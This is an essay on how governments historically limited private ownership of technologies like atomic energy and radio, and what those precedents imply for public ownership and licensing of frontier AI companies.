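# How governments took control of transformative technologies, and what follows for the ownership of frontier AI

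## What owners of a technology control, and how states limit it

Governments have repeatedly limited what private owners could do with powerful technologies. The British state bought out the country's telegraph companies. In the United States, Congress reserved atomic energy to the government, replaced ownership of radio frequencies with temporary licenses, and gave public officials some power over railroad rates. Some of these measures left owners in business with fewer powers, while others removed the owners altogether.

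The same choice has now come up over frontier AI, meaning the most capable current general-purpose AI models and the companies that develop them. Hajdari, in *Public ownership of AI?*, reported in June 2026 that Senator Bernie Sanders wanted the public to own half of AI companies such as OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, accepted the general principle but rejected the figure, while President Donald Trump spoke of making Americans "partners in this revolution." Although the three men used similar language, their positions may be far apart, because public ownership can mean a claim on the profits, control of the technology itself, or both.

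### Ownership as a bundle of rights

Ownership consists of several rights, which can be separated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Property and Ownership* (2004) breaks the ordinary title to a physical thing into a liberty to use it, a right to keep others off it, a power to let others use it and a power to transfer it to someone else. Owners of a business also care about setting terms for customers and taking the profits. Many philosophers and lawyers, following a 1961 essay by the jurist A. M. Honoré, call the whole collection a bundle, whose contents vary from case to case. Control rights are the rights in the bundle to decide what happens to an asset, who may use it and on what terms, as distinct from the right to the profits.

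A state can remove one property right and leave the others, as the U.S. Supreme Court case *Andrus v. Allard* (1979) shows. Federal law protects eagles and migratory birds, and in the 1970s some dealers in Native American artifacts held pieces containing feathers older than that protection. Federal regulations allowed the dealers to keep and transport these pieces but not to sell them. The dealers sued, and the Court upheld the ban. It found that the ban was not a taking under the Constitution, so the government owed the dealers no compensation. The Court reasoned that the dealers had not been forced to surrender the pieces, and that the loss of one traditional property right does not always amount to a taking. Congress had a practical reason to ban sales of old feathers, because they could not be reliably distinguished from new ones and a legal trade in them would have given cover to people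 who killed eagles. But the dealers lost the right their business depended on, even though they kept most of the others, so the number of rights removed is a poor measure of an owner's loss.

Some theorists reject the bundle picture and see ownership as a single, substantial relation between a person and a thing. A few of them add that talk of a divisible bundle obscures why property matters to a free society. Theorists who accept the bundle picture usually treat the right to exclude others as its most important element, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports a rival view that gives more weight to the owner's power to set the agenda for a thing's use. The disagreement affects how severe a given measure looks. An order to serve every customer is a severe restriction if exclusion is the core of ownership, even when the order leaves the company rich, but a fairly modest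 one if agenda-setting is the core. On the agenda-setting view, a rule that the company may build nothing new without an official's approval is much worse.

### The instruments of state control

Seven instruments recur in the history of state control over technology, here in rough order of severity.

| Instrument | What the state does | What the owner loses | What the owner keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
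| Compulsory license | Permits others to use a patented invention without the owner's consent, normally against a royalty | The power to refuse a user or name the price | The patent, its own use of the invention, royalty income |
| Duty to serve | Makes the business a common carrier, legally bound to serve all comers on reasonable and non-discriminatory terms | The choice of customers and the freedom to favor some of them | Title, management and profits |
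| Price control | Sets or caps what the company may charge | The power to set prices, and any profit above the permitted level | Title, daily management and a limited profit |
| License | Forbids an activity without official permission, which normally carries conditions and can be revoked | The freedom to operate as of right, and certainty about the future | Equipment, business and profits while the permission lasts |
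| Shareholding | Acquires part of the company's shares | Part of the future profits, and votes if the state's shares carry them | The remaining shares and, against a small state stake, usually control |
| Temporary seizure | Takes over the running of a business for a time, typically in a war or an emergency | Control for as long as the seizure lasts | Title, a possible claim to payment, and the prospect of getting the business back |
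| Nationalization | Transfers a company or industry from private to state ownership | Use, control, future profits and the power to sell | Whatever compensation the state pays |

The most common form of price control for American utilities has been rate-of-return regulation, which lets a company recover its costs plus a set percentage on the capital it has invested. A company with $100 million invested, yearly costs of $30 million and an allowed return of 8 percent may collect $38 million a year from its customers. The owners give up the chance of a windfall in exchange for a fair prospect of earning their money back. When a technology is still risky, this exchange can turn out badly or very well for them, depending on how the technology fares.

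The order of severity is only rough, and shareholding is the hardest instrument to place. The Trump administration invested $8.9 billion in the chipmaker Intel for a stake of about 10 percent, while Sanders wants a 50 percent stake in OpenAI. According to Hajdari, the 50 percent stake is meant to give the public decision-making power. A 10 percent stake does not do that by itself, and a revocable license with tight conditions can bind a company far more closely than a minority shareholder could.

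States also combine instruments, which together can limit an owner more than each would separately. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a woman who owns a building in a historic district. She is free to live in it, run a business from it or take in paying guests, and it is still her building, although the authorities forbid her to demolish it and build a tower on the site. If public agencies made most of the other decisions about it too, she would be closer to a steward of society's decisions, even if she still held the deed. A similar drift in an industry is called soft nationalization, in which the state gains increasing control over companies that stay privately owned, through contracts, approvals, security rules or minority stakes. Because no single step has to look dramatic, it is hard to say when the owners lost control.

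Whether the state must pay depends largely on the legal instrument it uses. The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires just compensation when the government takes private property for public use. The Congressional Research Service's *The Takings Clause of the Constitution* (2023) distinguishes two ways a case reaches court. The government may openly condemn a property, essentially admitting that it owes something, or an owner may sue over a measure that the government does not regard as a taking. Courts are strict about physical occupation. In 1982 the Supreme Court found a taking in a law that made landlords accept cable-television equipment filling about one and a half cubic feet on each building. A rule that merely lowers a property's value may require no compensation, as in the feather dealers' case. When the government does owe payment, the usual standard is fair market value.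 Justia's *Just Compensation* describes a case in which the Court applied that standard to a reserve of raisins. The protection also covers intangible property such as contract rights. The annotated *Constitution of the USA* adds that compensation follows "the owner's loss, not the taker's gain." A government that takes an asset of great strategic value therefore does not owe the owner for the asset's value to the government. The steel seizure of 1952 matters most for how these rules would apply to an AI developer.

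### Who owns frontier AI, and who paid for it

Anyone who has a frontier model's weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model, can run it with enough chips and data centers. According to Pejic (2026), in *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race*, the frontier was dominated until recently by Anthropic with Claude, OpenAI with ChatGPT and Google with Gemini. All three companies keep the weights of their strongest models private and sell access to the models.

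Frontier AI companies differ in how much of their hardware they own. Google has its own chips and cloud as well as its models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026) reports that Anthropic relies more heavily on rented cloud capacity, while OpenAI more often buys chips and servers directly. A government that wanted some control over Anthropic's models could therefore also work through the cloud companies that own the machines. Several of the older cases depended on a chokepoint, a scarce input or facility that a whole technology needs, so that whoever controls it controls the rest.

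Anthropic has already separated control from profit. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed before selling shares to the public, provides for a single share that carries 50.1 percent of the votes on general stockholder matters and no right to any profit. A company formed by the seven co-founders holds that share. A separate trust, whose members are supposed to have no financial interest in Anthropic, generally elects a majority of the board. The big strategic partners get a class of stock with full economic rights and, as a rule, no votes. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026), the filing projected that these two companies, the largest cloud partners, would together own more than a quarter of Anthropic.

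So at one of the leading developers, investing a great deal of money already does not bring control. The investors agreed to that and could have declined to invest, whereas a state that imposes the same separation of investment from control does so without asking for their consent.

Anthropic raised $65 billion in May 2026. In November it sold shares on the stock market and, at the same time, sold more privately to seven chip and cloud companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. Anthropic (2026) put the total at about $119.5 billion before expenses, of which nearly $2 billion went to existing shareholders who sold shares. Reuters' *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026) reported that OpenAI closed on $11 billion the same month, the first part of a round meant to raise up to $30 billion. One of the investors was MGX, which is backed by the government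 of Abu Dhabi, so not all of this capital is private.

Owners also bear real risk. In 2025 Anthropic took in nearly $4.6 billion but lost more than $8 billion on its operations. It has committed $518 billion to computing power over the next decade, and according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts a $518 Billion Price Tag on AI Ambition* (2026), it must pay most of that whether or not it uses the capacity. If demand falls short, its shareholders will bear the loss first, followed perhaps by the companies that built data centers expecting to be paid.

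Investors value frontier AI companies on their prospects, and these valuations change quickly. *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026) reported a valuation of $1.5 trillion for Anthropic, up from $965 billion in May. OpenAI's November round valued it at $1.25 trillion, less than the $1.5 trillion it had first sought. Google's AI work has no separate valuation because it is part of a much larger company. Anthropic's shares rose from about $82 to more than $110 in the week to December 1, so a government that had to buy the company at the market price would have had to pay about a third more at the end of that week than at its start.

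The public contribution is much harder to price. *An Alternative to Regulation* (Vincent, Bau and colleagues, 2023) argues for AI models that public bodies fund and govern, partly so that publicly funded research ends in public benefit rather than "private capture." It also points out that companies build their models on cultural data that very many people produced and shared, much of it over an internet that the paper treats as public in character. Both points seem fair, but the paper attaches no figures to either, and doing so would be difficult because nobody charged for the text of the web. The argument does establish that private investors did not pay for everything that went into the models. It leaves open how large a claim the public has in return, and whether that claim is to money, access or a say in decisions.

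### What a precedent can and cannot settle

Private investors have paid most of the visible cost of frontier AI, and they can argue that because they took the risk, the developers they backed should keep control. The historical cases offer evidence on whether having invested in a technology and taken the risk protected developers when a government wanted control of it.

Precedents show what governments did and how it went, but they can't settle what to do about AI, because governments have done many things they should not have done. Under the heading "History's lesson," Hajdari places the AI debate alongside the federal regulation of American railroads from 1887 and the French nationalization of gas, electricity and coal between 1944 and 1946. Those events show that such measures are possible in countries with strong traditions of private property. To recommend a similar measure for AI, one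 must also argue that the original measure was justified at the time and that AI resembles the older technology in the respects that justified it.

Defenders of private control also have to justify their position. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two reasons why private property always needs public justification: it lets owners decide about scarce resources without regard to others' needs, and it uses public force, at public expense, to uphold those decisions. For example, a steel-mill owner who wants to close the plant can call the police to remove workers who occupy it. That a company built a technology first is a reason, perhaps a strong one, for leaving it in charge, but it is not a sufficient justification by itself.

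Atomic energy, radio, railroads and the other cases are included because governments stepped in. Since the list leaves out technologies that governments mostly left alone, it cannot show how often investment has kept the state away. The cases can still show whether investment stopped a government that had already decided to act, and what it did for the owners in the settlement that followed.

To compare uranium with railway freight takes a fixed set of questions:

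- Who had paid for the technology, and who had borne the risk?
- Which rights did the state take, and which did it leave?
- By what legal means did it act?
- What did it pay?
- How did the arrangement turn out?

The first four questions mostly have answers in statutes, contracts and court records. The outcome is harder to judge because nobody can observe how the same industry would have fared under different control, and an arrangement may have worked well for twenty years and then badly for the next thirty.

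## Atomic energy: a state monopoly made in 1946 and loosened from 1954

In August 1946, a year after the bombing of Hiroshima, the U.S. *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* made it a crime for a private company to own a plant that could produce the explosive material for an atomic bomb. The Act also gave the government ownership of all such material in the country, made a large body of knowledge secret by default and revoked patents. Few American laws have closed a field to private owners so thoroughly. Yet very little property changed hands, because the government had already paid for nearly everything.

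### Who had paid for the bomb

The federal government spent about $2 billion on the Manhattan Project, the wartime program that built the atomic bomb. Newman and Miller wrote in *Patents and Atomic Energy* (1947) that public funds alone had made the release of atomic energy possible. They were hardly neutral, since Newman had been counsel to the Senate committee that prepared the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, but this claim is hard to dispute.

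Private companies did much of the work. Du Pont built and ran the plutonium works at Hanford, in Washington State, for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. A Union Carbide subsidiary ran a uranium plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. The companies supplied engineers and managers, while the government owned the plants and would have taken the loss if the bomb had failed.

The government had even filed for patents. Captain Robert Lavender, the patent adviser to the wartime research office, told senators that applications covered every detail of the work, including the bomb, and that the Patent Office kept them in separate safes. He had worried that outsiders would rush to file after the first explosion, before the government did. Newman and Miller remarked that any private person who built an atomic bomb would infringe the property of the American people.

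### The fight over who in government would decide

War Department lawyers drafted the first bill on postwar control of atomic energy, which Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson introduced in October 1945. It would have created a powerful part-time commission, allowed serving officers to hold top posts and set heavy penalties for leaks. Many Manhattan Project scientists campaigned against it because they feared the military would direct research. In December Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired a special Senate committee on atomic energy, introduced a rival bill that would put full-time civilians in charge.

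McMahon's bill became the Act after Congress amended it. News of a Soviet spy ring in Canada broke in February 1946 and helped the members of Congress who wanted more secrecy and a say for the armed forces. The Act put five civilians in charge of the new Atomic Energy Commission. A military committee could object to their decisions on weapons, and the Secretary of War or the Navy, if he agreed, could take the objection to the President.

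The two camps disagreed far more about military or civilian control than about public or private ownership. Property became a serious issue mainly over patents. Eleven senators had drafted the Senate's patent section and the full Senate had adopted it unanimously, but a former assistant patent commissioner told a House committee that it came from the Soviet constitution. At one stage the House replaced the section with a text that made no provision for secrecy, although, as Newman and Miller noted, the same House voted for the death penalty for leaking atomic data.

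### What the Act took

Section 4 made the Commission the exclusive owner of all facilities for producing fissionable material, chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium. Researchers could still own small facilities if the Commission judged that the facilities could not produce enough material for a bomb within a reasonable time. Congress set no numerical threshold for that judgment.

The same section let the Commission hire companies to run its plants, so the wartime arrangement continued. A contractor needed permission to subcontract and had to accept frequent inspections and follow the Commission's security rules. It earned money and built up know-how by running the plant, but it owned neither the plant nor its product.

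Section 5 gave the Commission title to all fissionable material, present and future, and required just compensation for anyone who had owned some. The Act directed the Commission to distribute enough material for widespread independent research. No applicant could receive enough for a weapon, and the Commission had to recall material from anyone who ignored its safety standards. A university laboratory could therefore hold and use plutonium without owning it, unlike the feather dealers in *Andrus v. Allard*, who kept title to their feathers but lost the right to sell them.

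Congress placed looser controls on uranium and thorium ore, which was further from being usable in a bomb. Private companies could still mine it, but nobody could sell, receive or export more than trivial amounts of mined ore without a license. The Commission could also guarantee prices, buy supplies or condemn deposits, again with compensation.

Peaceful uses needed a license under section 7, and the procedure was deliberately slow. Before the Commission could license a new kind of use, it had to report on the likely social, political, economic and international effects, and then wait until Congress had been in session for 90 days. A more important clause barred licenses for any activity that produced fissionable material as a by-product, apart from small-scale research. An ordinary uranium reactor makes plutonium as it runs, so the Act in effect ruled out private nuclear power stations,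 even if the Commission favored them.

Section 10 controlled information. It defined "restricted data" as all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material or using it to generate power, except what the Commission decided was safe to publish. Such data was restricted from the moment it was written down, no matter who produced it or paid for the work, and lawyers came to call it "born secret." Disclosing it to help a foreign nation could bring twenty years in prison, and if the aim was to injure the United States, a jury could recommend death.

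The idea's one famous court test came in 1979, when the government sued the magazine *The Progressive* to stop an article about the design of the hydrogen bomb. A judge issued a preliminary injunction, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar material. No higher court decided whether the Constitution allows the state to suppress knowledge that private citizens have put together themselves.

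### Patents on a bomb part and on a vacuum pump

A patent gives an inventor exclusive rights in return for publishing the invention in enough detail that others can copy it. That exchange makes no sense for bomb parts, because publication would show others how to make them. Wartime secrecy orders had only postponed publication, so Congress addressed the patents themselves in section 11. Newman and Miller explained the section's rules by distinguishing devices with one use from devices with several.

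Congress abolished patents on devices useful only for producing fissionable material or for atomic weapons. It revoked the patents already in force and promised their owners compensation, which was supposed to depend mainly on the royalties they could otherwise have earned.

A multiple-use device, such as the high-vacuum pump, also has a market outside atomic energy. Enriching uranium by isotope separation requires these pumps at certain stages. The pump's inventor could enforce the patent in full against other industries, but it had no force inside the Commission's separation plant. The Commission could license a rival manufacturer to make the same pump for the plant, and the inventor could claim compensation but could not stop the rival. Read literally, the rule covered any tool in use at Oak Ridge, including a hammer or a stepladder. Newman and Miller expected the Commission to keep buying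 from the patent owner in most cases, because working out compensation for part of a patent would be so troublesome.

They also argued that the inventor of a single-use device lost nothing of practical value, since the government was the only lawful customer. The argument is circular, because the Act itself made the government the only lawful customer. The inventor lost the market that might have developed without the Act. Nobody in 1946 could say what that market was worth, and for most bomb parts it was presumably worth nothing. The argument would be much harder to make about a technology that already had paying customers.

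Congress chose compulsory licenses for peaceful inventions. The Commission had to declare an important patent "affected with the public interest" when the purposes of the Act required it. After that, anyone licensed under section 7 to use atomic energy could use the invention for a reasonable royalty, and no court could order them to stop. The drafters exempted medical therapy from section 7 to help medicine, but this was a mistake, because only section 7 license holders had the right to use other people's patents. The inventor of an atomic cancer treatment could therefore charge whatever patients would pay, unless the Commission condemned the patent.

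### What the government paid

A Patent Compensation Board of at least two Commission employees considered the claims. It had to weigh how useful, new and important an invention was, what defenses an infringer could have raised in court, and how much of the research the federal government had funded. It could also consider the inventor's costs.

The claim of Enrico Fermi and his colleagues is a good test because the federal government had not paid for their discovery. In Rome in 1934, they found that slowing neutrons, for example by passing them through paraffin, makes them much more effective at causing nuclear reactions. They obtained an American patent on the process in 1940. The Hanford reactors used slow neutrons, so the patent covered a process the government needed.

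Years later James Ramey, by then a member of the Commission, told Congress that a government lawyer had asked Fermi during the negotiations what royalty the patent was worth, and Fermi had replied, "How about a penny a neutron?" A reactor running at one watt releases roughly 75 billion neutrons a second, so at Fermi's rate the government would have owed about $750 million per second of operation. In 1953 the government settled for $300,000, about 0.015% of the cost of the Manhattan Project.

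The Act made it expensive for owners to hold out for more compensation. An owner who rejected the Commission's figure for property it had taken received half that amount and had to sue for the rest. If the Commission had set $300,000 and the inventors had refused, they would have received $150,000 and had to sue for more. If a court had then set just compensation at $500,000, the government would have owed them another $350,000, perhaps years later.

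Other large claims ended similarly. *Incentives & Awards*, a federal review from about thirty years after the Act, counted four claims connected with billions of dollars' worth of reactors and enriched uranium. One of them concerned the basic patents on gaseous diffusion, the enrichment method used at Oak Ridge. The government settled all four for less than $1 million in total. Over three decades the Board took only 38 cases and decided 29. Claimants appealed seven decisions, and the courts upheld the Board in four. Half the cases took more than three years and four months, and one took eighteen years.

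The review credits the low settlements to the Board's thorough examination of the facts. At a 1964 hearing, Representative Craig Hosmer suggested instead that the Board wore inventors down until they would accept almost anything. Roland Anderson, who represented the Commission on patents, denied it and blamed much of the delay on the applicants. The settlements fit both accounts. The claims may have been weak, but the claimants also had no other buyer, and the Commission's own employees made the first decision on what it owed.

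### Letting private owners back in

In February 1954 President Eisenhower asked Congress to remove the prohibitions on private use and development of atomic energy, and the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 largely did so. Companies could now own and run reactors under a license. The government still owned the fuel but let companies use it. Congress also narrowed the ban on patents to inventions useful solely in atomic weapons.

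Compulsory licensing survived as a temporary measure. A few contractors had learned the business at public expense, and Eisenhower feared that they would use patents to shut out everyone else. He hoped that five years would be enough, but Congress extended the power in 1959, 1964, 1969 and 1974. Commission officials gave Congress an example in which a company had built a power reactor and was supplying a town when somebody else received a patent on a fuel element in that reactor. If the patent owner refused a license, the company could apply to the Commission, which could grant one and set the royalty, so the owner would be paid but could not shut the reactor down.

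By 1964 the Commission had never used its power to compel patent holders to license their inventions. It told Congress that having the power might itself prevent abuse, which may be true but is hard to check. A simpler explanation is that it had little need to compel anyone, because it held about 3,300 patents of its own and had granted more than a thousand licenses, mostly to small companies. American companies could use this technology without paying royalties because the public had financed the inventions and the government had kept the rights.

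Owners also wanted protection from the risks. Private insurers would cover only about $60 million of damage from a reactor accident, and manufacturers were unwilling to go ahead on those terms. In 1957 Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which added $500 million of public money and capped everyone's liability at the combined $560 million. The government thus took on part of the risk of private nuclear power, while the licensed companies kept the profits. A study for the Commission that year estimated that the worst accident it considered could cause $7 billion of property damage. Insurers and the Treasury would have covered 8 percent of that, and the victims would have had to ask Congress for the rest.

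Congress allowed private ownership of reactor fuel in 1964, although the government controlled uranium enrichment for decades longer. In 1974 Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted nuclear power and judged whether reactors were safe. Critics doubted that one agency could do both honestly. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over licensing, and another agency took over research. By then, according to *Incentives & Awards*, private companies had taken up most of the research on power reactors, apart from naval reactors and fast breeders.

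The monopoly served its main purpose, which was to keep bomb material out of private hands. But the Soviet Union still tested a bomb in 1949, with help from spies who had worked inside the US government's own project. The monopoly may also have delayed civilian nuclear power, though private companies might not have built reactors before 1954 even if the law had let them. Congress at least expected to get some things wrong, since the first section of the 1946 Act describes any legislation in the field as "subject to revision from time to time."

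### AI bills built on prior approval

The main AI bills in Congress would require private developers to submit to tests or obtain approval, but none would transfer ownership of frontier models to the government. They are therefore much closer to the 1954 Act than to the 1946 Act. As of early December 2026, Congress had passed none of them.

| Bill | What a developer would need | Who would do the testing | What could stop a model |
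|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley and Blumenthal's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Participation in a federal testing program before deployment | Department of Energy | A ban on deployment by developers that do not take part |
| MONITOR Act | Approval before release | Independent verification organizations | Refusal by a new regulator in the Commerce Department |
| SAFE AI Act | Tests before internal or external deployment, and compliance with federal safety standards | Government evaluators placed inside companies | An order from the Secretary of Commerce |
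| Revised FRONTIER Act | Evaluation, without binding federal safety standards | Independent verification organizations | Government power to block dangerous models |
| Ban Superintelligence Act | A permit to work on "advanced" AI | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence | Refusal of a permit, and a permanent ban on superintelligence |

A bill introduced by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal in September 2025 would put the Department of Energy, which inherited the weapons laboratories of the old Atomic Energy Commission, in charge of testing advanced AI systems. A developer that deployed such a system without taking part would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. The department would also prepare options for Congress, including nationalization, in case superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, seemed likely to arrive. The bill asks only for a plan and would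 not itself nationalize anything, but it would have the government consider for AI the kind of control it took over atomic energy in 1946.

Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compared the MONITOR, SAFE AI and FRONTIER bills in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act comes closest to how the government has licensed reactors since 1954, because a developer would need approval for each release. When officials are slow or unsure, a model that needs approval stays unreleased until they decide, whereas a model they only have the power to block can be released unless they act in time. Schiff's bill would write into law the Trump administration's existing practice of reviewing releases.

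The SAFE AI Act would give the government more control inside the companies. Its draft covers internal deployment, so a developer could not avoid the tests by keeping a model for its own staff. It would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, require developers to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep people meaningfully involved in the work. According to Hashim and colleagues, the center could in effect ban fully automated AI research. This would resemble the Commission's control over its contractors, with the large difference that the contractors worked in government plants with government money.

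The bill's emergency powers would apply almost at once, but most of its other measures would take effect after 18 months. The sponsors, two Democrats and a Republican, published an outline in November. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) presented the federal rules as a minimum that states could add to. The MONITOR and revised FRONTIER bills would also leave stronger state laws in force. This is a rapid change from September, when *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported on a Senate draft that combined a power to block models with an override of state AI laws.

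The FRONTIER Act has moved toward government control. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the original in July, proposing audits, incident reports and risk assessments under uniform national standards (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Representative Lori Trahan, one of the original cosponsors, has since revised it to add the power to block. Obernolte, her Republican partner on the original, has so far not formally joined the new version.

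The Ban Superintelligence Act is the most severe of the five. Senator Bernie Sanders and his House allies would permanently prohibit superintelligence and create a Cabinet department to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). The department would issue permits for other advanced AI. Its secretary would have complete access to developers' digital and physical infrastructure and could redefine "advanced" as the technology changes (Wilkins, 2026, *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*). The worst offenders could go to prison for twenty years. Under the 1946 Act, a person who willfully produced plutonium without authority faced at most five years, unless the aim was to harm the United States or help a foreign nation.

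The Atomic Energy Commission's history gives reason to question two choices in these bills. The first, made in three of them, is to put the regulator in the Commerce Department. The department's ordinary business includes helping American companies sell more, and it would also have to stop some of those companies from selling their best products. Congress took 28 years to separate promotion from regulation in atomic energy. A regulator inside the department with its own leadership and budget might be independent enough, but the Commission's experience is a reason to write both into the statute.

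The Price-Anderson Act limited reactor owners' liability to the public, whereas the SAFE AI draft would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Congress capped nuclear liability because private companies would not otherwise have built the industry it wanted. AI developers have needed no such encouragement, but if insurers refused to cover them under the new rules, the developers would probably ask for a cap too, and could cite Price-Anderson as a precedent.

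### How far the nuclear comparison goes

Some scholars use the nuclear case to study how governments behave when a new technology frightens them. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) examines the attempts between 1944 and 1951 to bring atomic energy under international control. It finds that radical proposals can win broad support when the danger seems great enough, though some of that support is shallow or cynical, and that secrecy plays a large and possibly harmful part. The comparison with AI seems most useful for lessons of this kind, which do not depend on any physical likeness between AI and uranium.

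Critics object to using the comparison to justify keeping AI in few hands. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nonproliferation suits AI badly because knowledge of how to build capable models is already widespread and the cost keeps falling, which makes restrictions hard to enforce. They add that relying on a few licensed developers would create single points of failure. They would rather make society better able to withstand misuse. Supporters of licensing can reply that the most capable models still come from a handful of companies with enormous data centers, and that licensing only has to cover those models. That is a fair answer while so few companies can build them, which depends heavily on computing chips being hard to get.

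Some sections of the 1946 Act fit frontier AI better than others. Title to fissionable material gave the Commission real control because a kilogram of plutonium can be in only one place, and inspectors can weigh it. Model weights can be copied, so a government that took title to them would control little if another copy existed abroad, and it could not recall them as the Commission could recall a laboratory's sample. The rules on production plants would apply better to data centers, which are large, expensive and difficult to hide.

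In 1946 the government already owned the plants, so it could declare a monopoly and settle the remaining private claims for very little. Most of the investment in frontier AI is private, so a government following the 1946 model would first have to buy out the owners at something like the market price, or face a lawsuit over whether it had to pay them.

The secrecy rules would be the cheapest part of the Act to copy, because Congress could declare certain training methods secret from the moment of discovery without buying shares in any company. They might also be the most intrusive. Du Pont's engineers had accepted secrecy along with a government contract, but a born-secret rule for AI would bind researchers who had signed no such contract and whose work private investors had financed.

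## Radio: temporary licenses in place of ownership

Private companies, churches, newspapers and amateurs built American broadcasting in the early 1920s, mostly with their own money. In atomic energy, by contrast, the government had paid for nearly everything before it declared a monopoly. Congress declared in the Radio Act of 1927 that none of these broadcasters owned the frequency it used, and paid them nothing for the claims it cancelled. They kept their transmitters and profits, but now needed a license that lasted three years at most.

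### Interference, the Navy and the first licenses

A receiver picks out a station by its frequency. When two nearby transmitters use the same frequency at the same time, the receiver picks up both, and listeners may be unable to follow either. Somebody has to prevent this interference by giving transmitters different frequencies or hours, or by limiting their power. Ships in distress depended on clear signals, and governments concluded early on that they had to prevent interference themselves.

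Congress passed the first American radio licensing law in August 1912, four months after the *Titanic* sank. Anyone who wanted to transmit needed a license from the Secretary of Commerce. The license was free and gave no exclusive right to a frequency, so Thomas Hazlett (1990) described it in *The Rationality of U.S. Regulation of the Broadcast Spectrum* as "zero-priced club admission to unlimited use of the band." This caused little trouble while most radio traffic was telegraph messages between two points.

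The 1912 Act also let the President take over private stations in wartime, with compensation. When the United States entered the First World War in April 1917, President Wilson gave the Navy control of the commercial stations, and the amateurs had to shut down. After the armistice, Navy Secretary Josephus Daniels asked Congress to make the Navy's monopoly permanent. The radio companies and thousands of amateurs objected, and a House committee shelved the bill in January 1919. Congress faced no similar opposition when it created a government monopoly over atomic energy in 1946, because there were no private reactor owners.

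The Navy did get a radio company it could trust, without the government buying shares or Congress passing a law. In 1919 the British-controlled Marconi company was negotiating to buy General Electric's best long-distance transmitters. Navy officers persuaded General Electric to refuse, and that October the company founded the Radio Corporation of America (RCA). RCA took over Marconi's American business and later became central to a large patent pool. It limited foreigners to a fifth of its stock and let an admiral attend its board meetings.

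### The courts take the first system apart

Regular broadcasting began in November 1920, when Westinghouse opened a station in Pittsburgh to sell more receivers. By the end of 1922 the country had 576 stations. Herbert Hoover, then Secretary of Commerce, started refusing new licenses where he expected interference, but a federal court ruled in 1923 that he had no authority to refuse anyone. He could still choose each station's wavelength and hours.

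Hoover lost that power too. According to Hazlett's 1987 working paper of the same title, he had limited a Zenith Radio station to two hours on Thursday nights, and only if a General Electric station in Denver did not want the time. Zenith moved to another wavelength without permission. In April 1926 a court held that Hoover could not assign wavelengths or hours, and in July the acting attorney general agreed. Almost 200 new stations went on the air over the next seven months, according to a later Supreme Court opinion, while existing ones changed frequency and raised their power as they liked.

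An Illinois court offered a way to prevent interference without a regulator. In late 1926 it ordered a newer station, Oak Leaves, to stay at least 50 kilocycles away from the frequency of an established station owned by the *Chicago Tribune*. The older station had gained a right to its frequency by using it first, as a homesteader did with unclaimed land. If other courts had followed, broadcasters would have owned their frequencies under ordinary property law.

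Some members of Congress had expected this. *Radio Regulation Revisited* (Moss and Fein, 2003) describes hearings in January 1926 at which Senator Robert Howell said he wanted to force any claims to the airwaves into the open "now, and not 25 years from now." Stephen Davis, the Commerce Department's solicitor, spoke up for the investors and said the department let a license pass to whoever bought the station because an expensive station would otherwise have only "a refuse value" to the owner's heirs or creditors. Senator James Couzens did not mind owners selling their equipment, but he objected to "creating a franchise value for the privilege to broadcast."

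Couzens and Howell won in December 1926, when Congress passed a stopgap resolution limiting new broadcasting licenses to 90 days. The resolution, reprinted in the U.S. Code's *Radio Act of 1927* chapter, also required every applicant to waive in writing any right to a wavelength based on earlier use.

### What the 1927 license gave and withheld

The *United States Radio Act of 1927* followed in February. It provided for private "use of such channels, but not the ownership thereof," for limited periods. Each license had to state that it gave no right to the frequency beyond its term. A new five-member Federal Radio Commission, with no more than three members from one party, could assign frequencies, power and hours. It could grant or renew a license only if that would serve the "public interest, convenience, or necessity," a standard Congress did not define.

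Owners also could not sell freely, since a license could change hands only with the government's written consent. Neither foreigners nor companies in which foreigners could vote more than a fifth of the stock could hold a license. RCA had adopted the same limit. The Commission could revoke a license for false statements or for breaking its rules. In a war or other emergency, the President could take over any station, and an owner who rejected the compensation offered would receive 75 percent of it and could sue for the rest. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 later copied this compensation arrangement but cut the first payment to 50 percent of the offer.

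The most effective clause required a broadcaster to sign away any claim to its wavelength before receiving a license, even if it had used that wavelength since 1922. Without a license, it could not broadcast. Congress therefore never had to take a frequency by eminent domain or set a price for it.

### What earlier investment was worth in court

In 1928 the Commission moved most stations to new frequencies and cut the power or hours of many. Some owners sued, and General Electric was one of the first to win. The Commission had shortened the evening hours of its station WGY in Schenectady, New York, which had been on the air since 1922. In *General Electric Co. v. Federal Radio Commission* (1929), the federal appeals court in Washington restored those hours because the cut would have deprived listeners of a good service. The court treated the company's investment mainly as evidence of what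 the public stood to lose.

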